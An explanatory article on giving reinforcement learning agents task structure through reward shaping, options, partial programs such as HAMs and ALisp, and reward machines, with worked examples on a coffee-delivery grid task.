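# Programs, automata and reward machines for telling reinforcement learning agents how a task is structured

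## How reinforcement learning works and where a designer can add structure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number it receives after every action. The agent can't perceive reward in the world by itself, so a person has to write code that computes it. Normally the agent receives only the code's output. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) saw little reason to hide the code itself, since it specifies what counts as success and an agent with access to that specification might learn faster. Researchers have tried several ways of giving agents this kind of knowledge since the late 1990s.

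Much of this work uses the same example, in which a robot must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without breaking any of the decorations in the building. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the building is a grid of 12 by 9 cells. The agent observes its own position, moves one cell at a time, and gets a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

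Suppose an agent starts in column 4, row 6, with the coffee machine one cell to the left and the office two cells down. If it moves left, right, down, down, it reaches the office with coffee and should receive a reward of 1. If it only moves down, down, it arrives without coffee and should receive 0. In both cases, the last step is the move down from (4, 5) to (4, 4). A reward function that takes only the state, the action and the next state must return the same number for that step each time, so it can't give both rewards. A reward that depends on what happened earlier, like this one, is non-Markovian.

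The decorations raise the same difficulty, as *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) points out, because the robot's position doesn't show whether it broke a vase ten steps ago. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this by ending the episode at the first breakage. A similar approach doesn't work for the coffee, because the episode has to continue after the robot collects it. The usual fix is to add memory to the state. One extra bit, "has coffee", turns 108 cells into 216 states and makes the reward an ordinary function of the state again. Somebody still has to decide what the bit should record, which requires knowing how the task is structured.

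Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no suitable Markovian reward function, so adding memory does not solve every case. For example, in an environment with two states and two actions in each, a designer might accept any behaviour except choosing the second action in both states, and regard the three acceptable behaviours as equally good. For all three to be optimal, both actions must be equally good in each state, so the forbidden combination is optimal too. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function where one exists.

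### States, values and the Q-learning update

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected discounted return:

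G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fourth step is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 at the start, so a shorter route to the same reward is worth more.

The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For an optimal policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

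The sum runs over possible next states and the maximum over next actions. An agent with the correct Q-values needs only to pick the highest one in each state. It does not know the probabilities, however, so Q-learning, a method from around 1990, replaces the sum with whatever the agent has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence.

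Suppose that every Q-value in the coffee task starts at 0, that α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and that the state includes the "has coffee" bit. On its first success the agent, carrying coffee, steps down from (4, 5) into the office and receives a reward of 1. The episode ends there, so the target is just the reward, and the Q-value of that step rises from 0 to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In a later episode the agent, again with coffee, steps down from (4, 6) to (4, 5). This step earns no reward, but the best Q-value at (4, 5) is now 0.5, so the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the Q-value rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. The true values of these two steps are 1 and 0.9, and the estimates approach them with further visits. The effect of the reward spreads backwards by roughly one step per episode, so learning is slow when the only reward comes at the end of a long task.

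When Q-values are stored in a table, the method converges to an optimal policy provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A common way to ensure this is to take the action with the highest estimated Q-value most of the time and a random one otherwise. Large problems have too many state-action pairs for a table, so the deep Q-network (DQN) of 2015 estimates Q-values with a neural network instead, but it is not guaranteed to converge.

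### Policy gradients, and whose experience counts

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. A neural network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent chooses its actions according to those probabilities for a while. The algorithm then makes actions that led to higher returns than expected more likely and the others less likely. A second network, the critic, usually estimates the expected return. The best-known policy-gradient method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which discourages large changes to the policy in a single round of updates.

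The estimated gradient applies to the policy that produced the data, so the data become outdated as the policy changes. PPO is therefore an on-policy method, meaning that it learns from experience gathered by the current policy or one very close to it. Off-policy methods can learn about one policy from experience gathered by another.

Q-learning is off-policy because of the maximum in its update, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). For example, if the best action at (4, 5) has a Q-value of 0.5 but the agent explores and takes one worth 0.1, Q-learning still computes its target from 0.5 and gets 0.45. SARSA, which Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes as on-policy, uses the action the agent actually took and gets 0.09. When the best path is also dangerous, Q-learning can settle on it, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), because its updates leave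 out the random exploratory steps that sometimes make the agent fall.

Whether a method is on-policy or off-policy is separate from whether it learns values or a policy. SARSA learns values and is on-policy. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and soft actor-critic (SAC) both train an explicit policy network and are off-policy, as is DQN. DDPG, SAC and DQN store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them many times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PPO as collecting fresh data, making several passes over it, and then discarding or heavily discounting it.

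Reusing past experience reduces the need for new trials, but off-policy updates to a neural network that learns from its own estimates can diverge. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends PPO when new trials are easy to collect, as in parallel simulation, and off-policy methods when time on a real robot is limited. PPO can also reuse past data, and *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes several variants that keep old trajectories and re-evaluate them. The choice of learning method also matters for adding structure, because some methods turn one real step into several imagined ones, each at a different stage of the task, and off-policy learners can train on these directly.

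### Actions that last several steps

An action in an MDP lasts one step, but a person planning an errand thinks in longer units, such as "go to the coffee machine". Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) added such units to the theory in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* and called them options. An option has three parts: the set of states where it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. Their example is opening a door. The option may start only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step.

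An agent that chooses only among options, and runs each to its end, faces a semi-Markov decision process, in which a choice may take any number of steps. Q-learning needs one change:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Here o is the option, k is the number of steps it took, and r is the discounted reward collected during those steps. If the walk to the coffee machine takes six steps, the value of what follows is multiplied by 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

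Sutton and colleagues tried this in a grid of four rooms where a third of moves went in the wrong direction. They supplied eight ready-made options, two per room, each leading to one of the room's exits. With the goal in a hallway, a planner that used these options had a complete optimal policy after two sweeps through the states. After the same number of sweeps, a planner that used single moves had correct values only for cells within two steps of the goal. Learning agents with the options also reached the goal much sooner, even in their first episode.

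Then the researchers moved the goal to the middle of a room. The agent that had only the hallway options now did worst in the long run, because it could reach the goal only by chance while moving from one exit to another. Adding options to the ordinary actions doesn't change the best achievable return, but replacing the ordinary actions with options can lower it, because the agent can then find at most the best policy its options permit.

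### Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

A designer can also leave the actions unchanged and give the agent extra reward for progress, but this can go wrong if the rewards are chosen carelessly. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not penalise riding away, and the cyclist rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Every move along a row of positions has a reward of −1, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move forward. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this forever collects more than the reward of 100 at the goal.

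The paper behind those slides, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, supplied the remedy. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to every step the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, the positions get potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move still gains 3, but a backward move now loses 3, so going back and forth reduces the total reward by 2, as it did before the designer changed the rewards.

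The general argument is a cancellation. Discount the added terms along a trajectory and write them out:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each intermediate potential is added at one step and subtracted at the next, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If terminal states have a potential of 0, the added rewards in a finished episode total −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent did, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the condition on terminal states is essential because each step subtracts the potential added by the previous one, and no step follows the last to subtract its potential. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment,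 no other form of added reward carries the guarantee.

Their experiments already included a task with stages, in which the agent had to collect numbered flags in order. The state recorded the flags collected so far. The potential rose with each flag, and learning time fell substantially.

The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how quickly an agent finds it. Müller and Kudenko used the ideal potential, the true optimal value of each state, on a 25-by-25 grid. Q-learning converged quickly when all Q-values started at 0, but failed to converge within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or at −1. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained PPO agents to cross a grid with a line of lava. A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning, but one based on straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit and more than doubled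 lava deaths early in training.

The terminal rule accounts for part of this. Both potentials were negative away from the goal, so a step into lava, where the potential jumps to 0, brought an immediate bonus. Halfway along the route, that bonus was about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, compared with 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the bonuses still add up to the same total whether the agent ends in lava or at the goal, but an untrained agent has not learned that yet. The guarantee is still worth having, since none of the 20 runs with a progress bonus that lacked the potential-based form learned the task.

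### Where the designer's knowledge enters

For the coffee errand, a designer knows from the start that coffee comes before the office and that decorations are always off limits. Researchers have added this kind of knowledge to quite different parts of the reinforcement learning setup.

The designer can add structure by restricting the set of behaviours open to the agent. The designer writes a partial program, such as "get coffee, then go to the office", and the agent learns the routes. This leaves the agent much less to search through, but, as in the four rooms, it cannot learn a good behaviour that the program excludes.

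The designer can instead build the task's stages into the reward, without restricting the agent's choices. One way to do this is with a reward machine, a finite-state machine that takes detected events as input and outputs the reward at each step. Its state records progress through the task, as the "has coffee" bit does here, but it works for a whole class of tasks.

Some designers prefer to state the task as a logical formula, which software can translate into a machine that gives out the reward. The errand is F(coffee ∧ X F office) ∧ G ¬decoration in the notation of *Beyond Sliding Windows*, where F means "eventually", X means "next" and G means "always".

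The designer can also use the program as an instruction. The policy then takes the program as an input alongside the state, and the aim is an agent that can carry out programs it was not trained on.

All of these depend on a person writing the structure correctly. A fifth view is that the structure should be learned or generated. *RM-VLM* (2026) produces a reward machine from a task description in ordinary language. Parac and colleagues infer the machine during training from the agent's own record of events, and in their experiments these agents did about as well as agents with hand-written machines. Most earlier methods of this sort assumed that events are detected without error, and when a detector errs, its mistakes end up in the learned machine.

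## Constraining the agent with a partly written program

A person who programs a robot by hand has to write down what it should do in every situation, whereas a reinforcement learning agent normally starts with no instructions. In the late 1990s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to work on approaches between these two. People who know something about a task usually know part of how to do it, and *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell, 2000) called a partial description of the desired behaviour "the most obvious form of prior knowledge". In a partial program, the designer marks each place where the best decision is unknown as a choice point, and the agent learns what to do there.

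Partial programs have a precedent in hierarchical task network planners, which use a library of recipes for breaking a large activity into smaller ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (1998), Parr and Russell noted that such planners could produce plans of tens of thousands of steps, while planners without a library were limited to tens of steps. A partial program gives a learning agent roughly the same help, and the designer can choose how strict it is, from no constraint at all to a finished controller.

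A partial program also avoids the need to set rewards for subgoals. Some researchers at the time gave their agents a fixed reward for each subgoal, but it is hard to know how much a subgoal should be worth relative to the whole task. An agent with a partial program keeps learning from the original reward. Parr and Russell trace the idea of partial programs to earlier work by Hsu, who combined them with a logical planner in a deterministic world. Parr and Russell made the idea work in an MDP, with a learning algorithm that provably converges.

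### Machines that call other machines

Parr and Russell wrote their partial programs as hierarchies of abstract machines (HAMs). Each one is a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and it can run other machines as subroutines. Its states have different jobs:

- The start state is where the machine begins.
- An action state performs one action in the environment.
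- A call state runs another machine and waits for it to finish.
- A choice state has several possible next states, and the agent must learn which to take.
- A stop state ends the machine and returns control to the one that called it.

After an action or a call, the next machine state can depend on what the agent observes, so a machine can keep the agent moving down a corridor until the agent detects a crossing.

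For the coffee errand, a top machine would call "go to the coffee machine", then "go to the office", and then stop. Each of the two lower machines would choose a direction, move, and repeat until the robot arrived. The agent doesn't have to discover that coffee comes first. It also no longer needs the "has coffee" bit, because the machine that is running shows which half of the errand the robot is on. But this program leaves every move open, so there are still about two choice points for each cell of the grid, and the agent has nearly as many values to learn as before. The designer would have to specify more of the program to reduce that number further.

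Parr and Russell's test program fixed much of the agent's behavior. The environment was a maze of about 3,600 states, with obstacles in the corridors. One move in five went sideways, and the goal gave a reward of 5. The top machine chose one of four directions and got control back only at corners and crossings. On the next level down, a separate machine for each direction moved along the corridor until something blocked the way, then chose among four responses, two that backed away from the obstacle and two that followed the wall. The lowest level carried out these responses as single moves. Wall-following fails at an obstacle that is concave in the direction of travel, while backing off works everywhere in this maze but can waste time. The agent had to learn which was better at each place.

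### Learning only at the choice points

An agent running a HAM has a pair of states, one in the environment and one in the machine. At an action state, the environment changes according to its usual probabilities and the machine moves on by its own rules. At a choice state, only the machine's state changes, no time passes and there is no reward. Parr and Russell proved that the environment and machine together form an MDP. Its optimal policy is the best policy that the HAM allows in the original environment, a property called hierarchical optimality.

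The set of all pairs can be very large, but most of them don't matter. Some can never occur, and the agent has nothing to decide in pairs where the machine is not at a choice state. Parr and Russell showed that these pairs can be removed, leaving a semi-Markov decision process whose states are just the choice points. Andre and Russell give an example in which the machine and the environment each have four states, making 16 pairs. Only one of the machine's states is a choice state, so it appears in four pairs. Two of those are unreachable, which leaves the agent two situations to learn about.

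If the environment's probabilities are known, a planner can build this smaller process and solve it directly. In the maze, policy iteration, a standard exact method, took 4,544 seconds on the original problem and 185 seconds on the reduced one. Building the reduced problem took another 866 seconds with code that the researchers described as rather underoptimised, but the total was still less than a quarter of the original time.

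A learning agent does not know the probabilities, and HAMQ-learning lets it work on the reduced problem without ever constructing it. The agent remembers its last choice point and what it chose there, and it keeps two running totals, the reward R and the discount B. They start at 0 and 1. After every environment step with reward r, the agent updates them in this order:

R ← R + B r

B ← γB

When it reaches the next choice point, it updates the value of its last choice and resets the totals:

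Q([s, m], c) ← Q([s, m], c) + α [ R + B max Q([s′, m′], c′) − Q([s, m], c) ]

Here s and m are the environment and machine states at the last choice point, c is the choice made there, and s′ and m′ are the states at the new choice point. The update is the same as for options, except that the table is also indexed by the machine state.

Suppose the robot meets an obstacle and chooses to follow the wall, which takes three moves, each with a reward of −1. With γ = 0.9, the totals change as follows.

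| After | R | B |
|---|---|---|
| the choice | 0 | 1 |
| move 1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| move 2 | −1.9 | 0.81 |
| move 3 | −2.71 | 0.729 |

If the best choice at the next choice point has an estimated value of 10, the target is −2.71 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58. With an old estimate of 2 and α = 0.5, the estimated value of following the wall at that obstacle rises to 2 + 0.5 × 2.58 = 3.29. The agent makes one update where ordinary Q-learning would make three, and that single update passes information about the goal back three moves.

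In the maze, ordinary Q-learning needed 9,000,000 iterations to reach the level that HAMQ-learning reached after 270,000, about 33 times as many. Even after 20,000,000 iterations, it had not caught up with HAMQ-learning. These are averages over ten runs on one maze with one program. Parr and Russell attribute the speed-up to their own knowledge of how to get around the maze, which the HAM gave the agent. They also note that techniques such as eligibility traces, which pass each reward back over many earlier steps, could have improved Q-learning's results, but the same techniques work with HAMQ-learning.

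### Programmable machines and the Deliver–Patrol task

The maze program took 37 machines. One reason is that a HAM has no parameters, so a designer who wants the same behaviour in four directions must write it four times. Andre and Russell compared writing HAMs to wiring up Boolean circuits when one could be writing Java. Their extension, Programmable HAMs (PHAMs), added features that programmers take for granted:

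- Parameters let one machine serve many purposes. Walk(d), with a direction d, replaces separate machines for walking north, south, east and west.
- Interrupts suspend whatever the agent is doing when a condition becomes true, run another machine, and then resume.
- Aborts do the same without resuming.
- Memory variables store facts that the program will need later.

Andre and Russell tried the language on a task they called Deliver–Patrol, in which a simulated robot works in a building of similar rooms. The robot collects mail at one place and delivers it to others, and in between it can patrol four locations where extra rewards sometimes appear. It loses reward for hitting walls or furniture. It has to recharge its battery and clean its camera lens, since a dirty lens leads to crashes. It can move fast or slowly, but moving fast makes collisions more likely.

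Interrupts matter for jobs like cleaning the lens, which the robot should do whenever the lens gets dirty, whatever else is going on. In a HAM, the designer would have to insert a check for dirt after every state of every machine, but in a PHAM one interrupt at the top level is enough. A low battery calls for an abort instead. The complete PHAM program had 9 machines. The equivalent HAM needed 63, many of them with considerably more states, because a HAM needs separate states for every combination of parameters, memory contents and interrupt conditions. The maze program shrank from 37 machines to 7.

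The environment had 38,400 states, which the program reduced to 7,816 choice points. The number of values to learn fell by a larger factor, from 307,200 Q-values for ordinary Q-learning (eight per state) to 15,800 for the PHAM agent (about two per choice point). Most of this reduction came from having fewer decisions to make, and the rest from having fewer alternatives at each. Averaged over 25 runs, the PHAM agents learned far faster than ordinary Q-learning, though partly by waiting in the mail room when the designers had expected them to patrol. Andre and Russell also tested a more complete program that left only the robot's speed open.

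An equivalent HAM has the same choice points and learns just as fast, so none of the speed-up is due to the new features of PHAMs. These features instead make the program easier to write, which matters because the approach depends on somebody writing one for every task.

### ALisp and the three parts of a Q-value

The next step was to stop drawing machines and use a real programming language. ALisp is essentially the language Lisp with added commands for open choices. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, explain it with a taxi that moves around a grid and serves passengers. Each passenger has a location, a destination and a level of generosity, which determines the fare. Every time step has a fixed cost. In outline, the program is:

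```
serve:
    choose a waiting passenger
    navigate to the passenger, pick up
    navigate to the destination, drop off

navigate(target):
    until the taxi is at the target:
        choose north, south, east or west, and move
```

The taxi repeats "serve" until the episode ends. The agent has to learn which passenger to choose and which way to drive. The machine's half of the joint state is now the whole state of the running program: the current line, the contents of memory, and the stack of unfinished subroutines.

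That last part is useful because it gives the agent information that the environment doesn't. In his talk *Life*, Russell (2012) pointed out that "while navigating to (x, y)" is a fact about the program, not the world. An agent that knows it is navigating to (x, y) can use the obvious rule that moving closer is good, but one that sees only the environment has no destination to measure the distance to.

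The subroutines also divide the future into natural stretches, and ALisp uses them to split each Q-value into a sum. For a choice u in joint state ω,

Q(ω, u) = Qr(ω, u) + Qc(ω, u) + Qe(ω, u)

where Qr is the expected reward while the agent carries out u, Qc is the expected reward after that until the current subroutine ends, and Qe is everything after the subroutine exits. There is no discounting in this version.

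Suppose the taxi is four cells from its target, each move earns a reward of −1, and moves never fail. Qr is −1 for every move, while Qc is −3 for a move towards the target, since three moves remain, and −5 for a move away. The third part, Qe, includes the fare for this passenger and every later one, so it depends on nearly everything in the environment. But "navigate" can end in only one way, with the taxi at its target and everything else unchanged. Qe is therefore the same for all four directions, and the agent can ignore it when choosing between them.

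The rest depends only on where the taxi is and where it is going. On a grid of 6 by 6 cells with two passengers, the environment has 15,552 states but at most 36 × 36 = 1,296 combinations of position and target. Ignoring the parts of the state that don't matter for a decision is called state abstraction. It also lets the agent learn to drive once and use the skill for every passenger. *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell, 2002) showed how to use state abstraction without giving up hierarchical optimality. On two versions of the taxi task, its agents learned better policies faster and transferred skills from one problem to the other.

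The choice of passenger is different, because it determines where the taxi ends up. Suppose one passenger would earn the taxi 8 after costs but wants to go to a remote corner, and another would earn it 6 and wants to go to the centre. If the taxi can expect to earn another 10 after a drop-off in the corner and another 14 after one in the centre, the second passenger is the better choice, with a total of 20 rather than 18, but an agent that ignored Qe would take the first.

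MAXQ, a framework that Thomas Dietterich developed in the same period, does ignore it. MAXQ uses only Qr and Qc, so each subroutine learns what is best for itself regardless of why the agent called it. The result is recursive optimality, a weaker property than hierarchical optimality. The designer can correct for this by adding an artificial reward for ending a subroutine in a good state, but has to choose its size in advance. In an experiment by Marthi and colleagues, the recursively optimal learner settled on a slightly worse policy than the others because, as in the example, it was too willing to serve generous passengers going to remote places.

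Leaving out Qe does give MAXQ an advantage. Qr and Qc concern events within one subroutine and usually depend on few variables, whereas Qe can depend on most of them, so the number of values to learn can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Marthi and colleagues found a way to avoid this in many cases. The agent learns how likely each subroutine is to end in each possible state and takes the values of those states from the calling subroutine's Q-values, so it doesn't have to learn Qe directly. Those Q-values in turn depend on values from the subroutine above, and so on up to the top of the program.

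This form makes it easier to see what a subroutine can ignore. The stock market affects the future wealth of a taxi driver who owns shares, but the driver needn't check it before turning left, because the turn doesn't affect the market. In general, the only variables that matter after a subroutine ends are those that it affects and that are relevant to the subroutine that called it. The researchers tested this by adding ten possible levels of traffic, which determined whether the taxi paid a toll. Without the simplification, the agent learned to drive as before but had trouble learning to choose passengers reliably. With it, the agent learned as quickly as it had without traffic.

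In a harder version, the traffic changed at every time step, so the choice of passenger now affected the traffic at the end of the trip, but only through how long the trip took. The agent only had to predict time and position, and learn separately how traffic changes over time. This again made learning much faster. But if the taxi can also take a fast road with a risk of falling off a cliff, the time a trip takes depends on whether the driver will later decide to hurry, which depends on the traffic. Marthi and colleagues found no compact exact solution for such cases and suggested approximations.

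### Programs for several agents at once

All of these programs do one thing at a time, but some tasks involve many bodies. In Russell's example, the player of a computer game directs a group of peasants who gather gold and wood. Each peasant has seven possible actions, so 15 peasants have 7¹⁵, or about 4.7 trillion, joint actions at each step.

Marthi, Russell and colleagues (2005), in *Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, argued that designers can best express what they know about such tasks as several programs that run side by side. Their language, Concurrent ALisp, gives each peasant its own thread, for example "gather wood" or "gather gold". The program can start and end threads and move peasants between them. When several threads reach choice points at once, the agent makes one joint choice for all of them, so the peasants can coordinate, for instance to avoid collisions.

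This breaks the three-part split, because the threads' subroutines begin and end at different times. It also makes it hard to tell which peasant earned a reward. If one peasant brings back gold while another stands idle, both receive the same reward, so standing idle looks like a success. Russell called learning with many peasants "hopelessly slow" under these conditions. The solution is to divide the reward among the threads, so that a thread receives reward only when its own peasant delivers something or collides with another. Each thread j then learns its own function Qj(ω, u), the reward it can expect after the joint choice u, and the agent picks the joint choice with the highest sum Q₁ + … + Qₙ. The agent still aims for the best overall result, because the divided rewards add up to the original one. Each thread's value can also be split by subroutine again.

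### Skipping the steps inside the program

In 2017 Bai and Russell, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines by Leveraging Internal Transitions*, removed an inefficiency that affects programs with many levels. Such a program often reaches one choice point directly after another, with no action in between. In their version of the taxi task, for example, the agent chooses between "get" and "put" and, if it chooses "get", must immediately choose a direction. Nothing has happened in the environment, and the designer's code alone determines which choice comes next. So the value of "get" must equal the value of the best direction:

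Q(s, z, c) = max Q(s, z′, c′)

Here z is the program's stack at the first choice point and z′ the stack at the second.

HAMQ-learning doesn't use this fact. It keeps a separate table entry for "get" and moves it towards the right value a little at a time. With the researchers' learning rate of 0.125, if the best direction is worth 5 and the entry for "get" starts at 0, the first update raises it only to 0.625. Their algorithm, HAMQ-INT, looks up the value of the best direction and uses 5 immediately.

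The agent finds these internal transitions by itself. It keeps a clock that advances only when it acts, so if the clock reads the same at two choice points, the transition between them must be internal. It also records the results of the program's tests, such as "is the taxi at its target?". Whenever the results are the same, the same transition follows, even in a state the agent has never visited. The method therefore also works when the environment has continuous states.

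Averaged over 400 runs of the taxi task, HAMQ-INT clearly outperformed HAMQ-learning, which was ahead of the stronger of two MAXQ versions early in training. The comparison with MAXQ isn't quite even, because the HAM specified that the taxi must reach the passenger before picking them up, whereas the MAXQ agents had to learn that order.

Bai and Russell's second test was much larger. In RoboCup Keepaway, three simulated footballers try to keep the ball from two opponents, with continuous positions and noisy movements, and the reward is the number of time steps they keep it. *Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Keepaway* (Bai, Russell and Chen, 2017) describes the design. Each footballer runs a copy of one program written for a single player, and the copies wait for each other at choice points and choose jointly. The strongest competing method chose among ready-made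 options and had a hand-written routine for moving into open space. The HAM players had to learn their own version of that routine from choices about when to move, in which direction and how fast. They did worse at first but overtook the competing method after about 15 hours of training, and HAMQ-INT did best. This is the best evidence that partial programs can work outside small grids, although the opponents followed a fixed and simple strategy.

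### What became of partial programs

Golog, a logic-based language for controlling robots, also lets a programmer leave the choice of an action or an argument open. Beck and Lakemeyer (2011) worked on agents that learn to make those choices. Their method groups all states from which the program has the same expected reward, which serves the same purpose as state abstraction in ALisp.

Direct work on HAMs and ALisp seems to have slowed after 2017. The published code, *programmable-reinforcement-learning*, is entirely in Common Lisp, while most reinforcement learning software today is in Python. The learning algorithms are all related to Q-learning or SARSA, and much of the field has since moved to policy gradients.

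The general idea has lasted better than the languages. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, places HAMs and PHAMs at the beginning of programmatic reinforcement learning. Later work in that area has agents produce programs in small purpose-built languages, or uses large pretrained models. Behind this change was a question Russell's talk had already raised, where the ALisp programs were supposed to come from. In the Berkeley work, an expert wrote each one by hand. The survey is mostly about agents that find such structure for themselves. It adds that finding the structure takes computation and sometimes extra experience, which a hand-written program doesn't require, so it is worthwhile only if the agent can use the result for long enough.

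## Writing the reward as a finite-state machine

A partial program is extra work for the designer, but somebody has to write a reward function for every task anyway. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) builds on this fact. The designer often doesn't know the environment's transition probabilities, but does know the reward function and can give it to the agent.

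For this to help, the reward function has to be in a form that a learning algorithm can use. Earlier methods generated rewards from a designer's description of the goal, written as a sequence of subgoals or a logical formula. Toro Icarte and colleagues had designers write the reward function itself as a finite-state machine. This lets a designer reward some behaviours more than others, rather than only distinguish success from failure.

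### States, events and rewards

A reward machine responds to events. The designer chooses a set P of propositions that matter for the task, such as "coffee", "office" and "decoration". A labelling function L(s, a, s′) maps each environment step to the set of propositions that are true after it. In the office grid, this set is empty for most steps.

In the later and fuller paper by Toro Icarte and colleagues, a reward machine has five parts:

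- U is a finite set of states.
- u₀ is the initial state.
- F is a finite set of terminal states, separate from U, which end the episode. It is empty for tasks that never end.
- δᵤ is the state-transition function. It takes the current machine state and the set of true propositions, and returns the next machine state.
- δᵣ is the state-reward function. It assigns a reward function to each state in U.

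The function δᵤ maps U × 2ᴾ to U ∪ F, where 2ᴾ is the collection of all sets of propositions. The function δᵣ maps U to functions from S × A × S to the real numbers. Because δᵣ returns a whole reward function, a designer could penalize the robot for using energy in one stage of a task and not in another.

Most examples need only a simple reward machine, in which δᵣ takes the machine state and the true propositions and returns a number. Every simple machine is a special case of the full version, because the reward function for state u can apply the labelling function to the step and look up the number. The 2018 definition attached rewards to transitions and had no terminal states, so its machine for the coffee errand needed two extra states, one for a finished errand and one for a broken decoration.

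### The coffee errand, event by event

The current version of that machine has only two states besides the terminal one. It is in u₀ while the robot has no coffee and in u₁ once it has some.

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ | office | end | 1 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

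Suppose again that the robot starts in column 4, row 6, with the coffee one cell to the left and the office two cells down. A successful episode goes like this:

| Move | New position | True propositions | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | (3, 6) | coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 5) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | office | u₁ → end | 1 |

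Now suppose that there is a decoration just to the right of the office, and the robot sets off without coffee:

| Move | New position | True propositions | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down | (4, 5) | none | u₀ | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | office | u₀ | 0 |
| right | (5, 4) | decoration | u₀ → end | 0 |

Both episodes include the move from (4, 5) to (4, 4), and the labelling function returns "office" both times. The reward differs because the machine is in u₁ in one case and u₀ in the other. In the failed episode, the robot could still have gone back for coffee after reaching the office without it. The episode failed when the robot broke the decoration.

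With these rewards, a robot that breaks a decoration loses only what it could still have earned, so a robot that has no chance of finishing has no reason to be careful. In *Lecture 2*, Alechina and Logan avoid this by giving a reward of minus infinity for breaking a decoration.

Other tasks need machines with loops or branches. To make the robot patrol locations A, B, C and D in order, Toro Icarte and colleagues used four states in a ring, with a reward of 1 each time the robot reaches D and the machine returns to its initial state. The machine for delivering both coffee and mail branches according to which item the robot collects first, and the branches rejoin when it has both.

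### Pairing machine states with environment states

If the agent observes only its position, the reward still depends on history from its point of view. The agent therefore also has to observe the machine's state. The environment and the machine together form a new MDP, the cross-product, whose states are pairs (s, u). Its transition probabilities and rewards are:

p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

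r′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′)

The environment changes with the same probabilities as before, and its step determines the machine's next state. After the machine reaches a terminal state, it stays there and all rewards are 0. The reward now depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, so it is Markovian. Moving down always earns 0 from ((4, 5), u₀) and 1 from ((4, 5), u₁).

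Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a policy has the same expected return in the cross-product as in the original task. Any learning method for MDPs therefore works without changes, and if it converges to an optimal policy for the cross-product, that policy is also optimal for the task. Q-learning, for example, only needs the machine state u as an extra index, so it learns Q(s, u, a) instead of Q(s, a).

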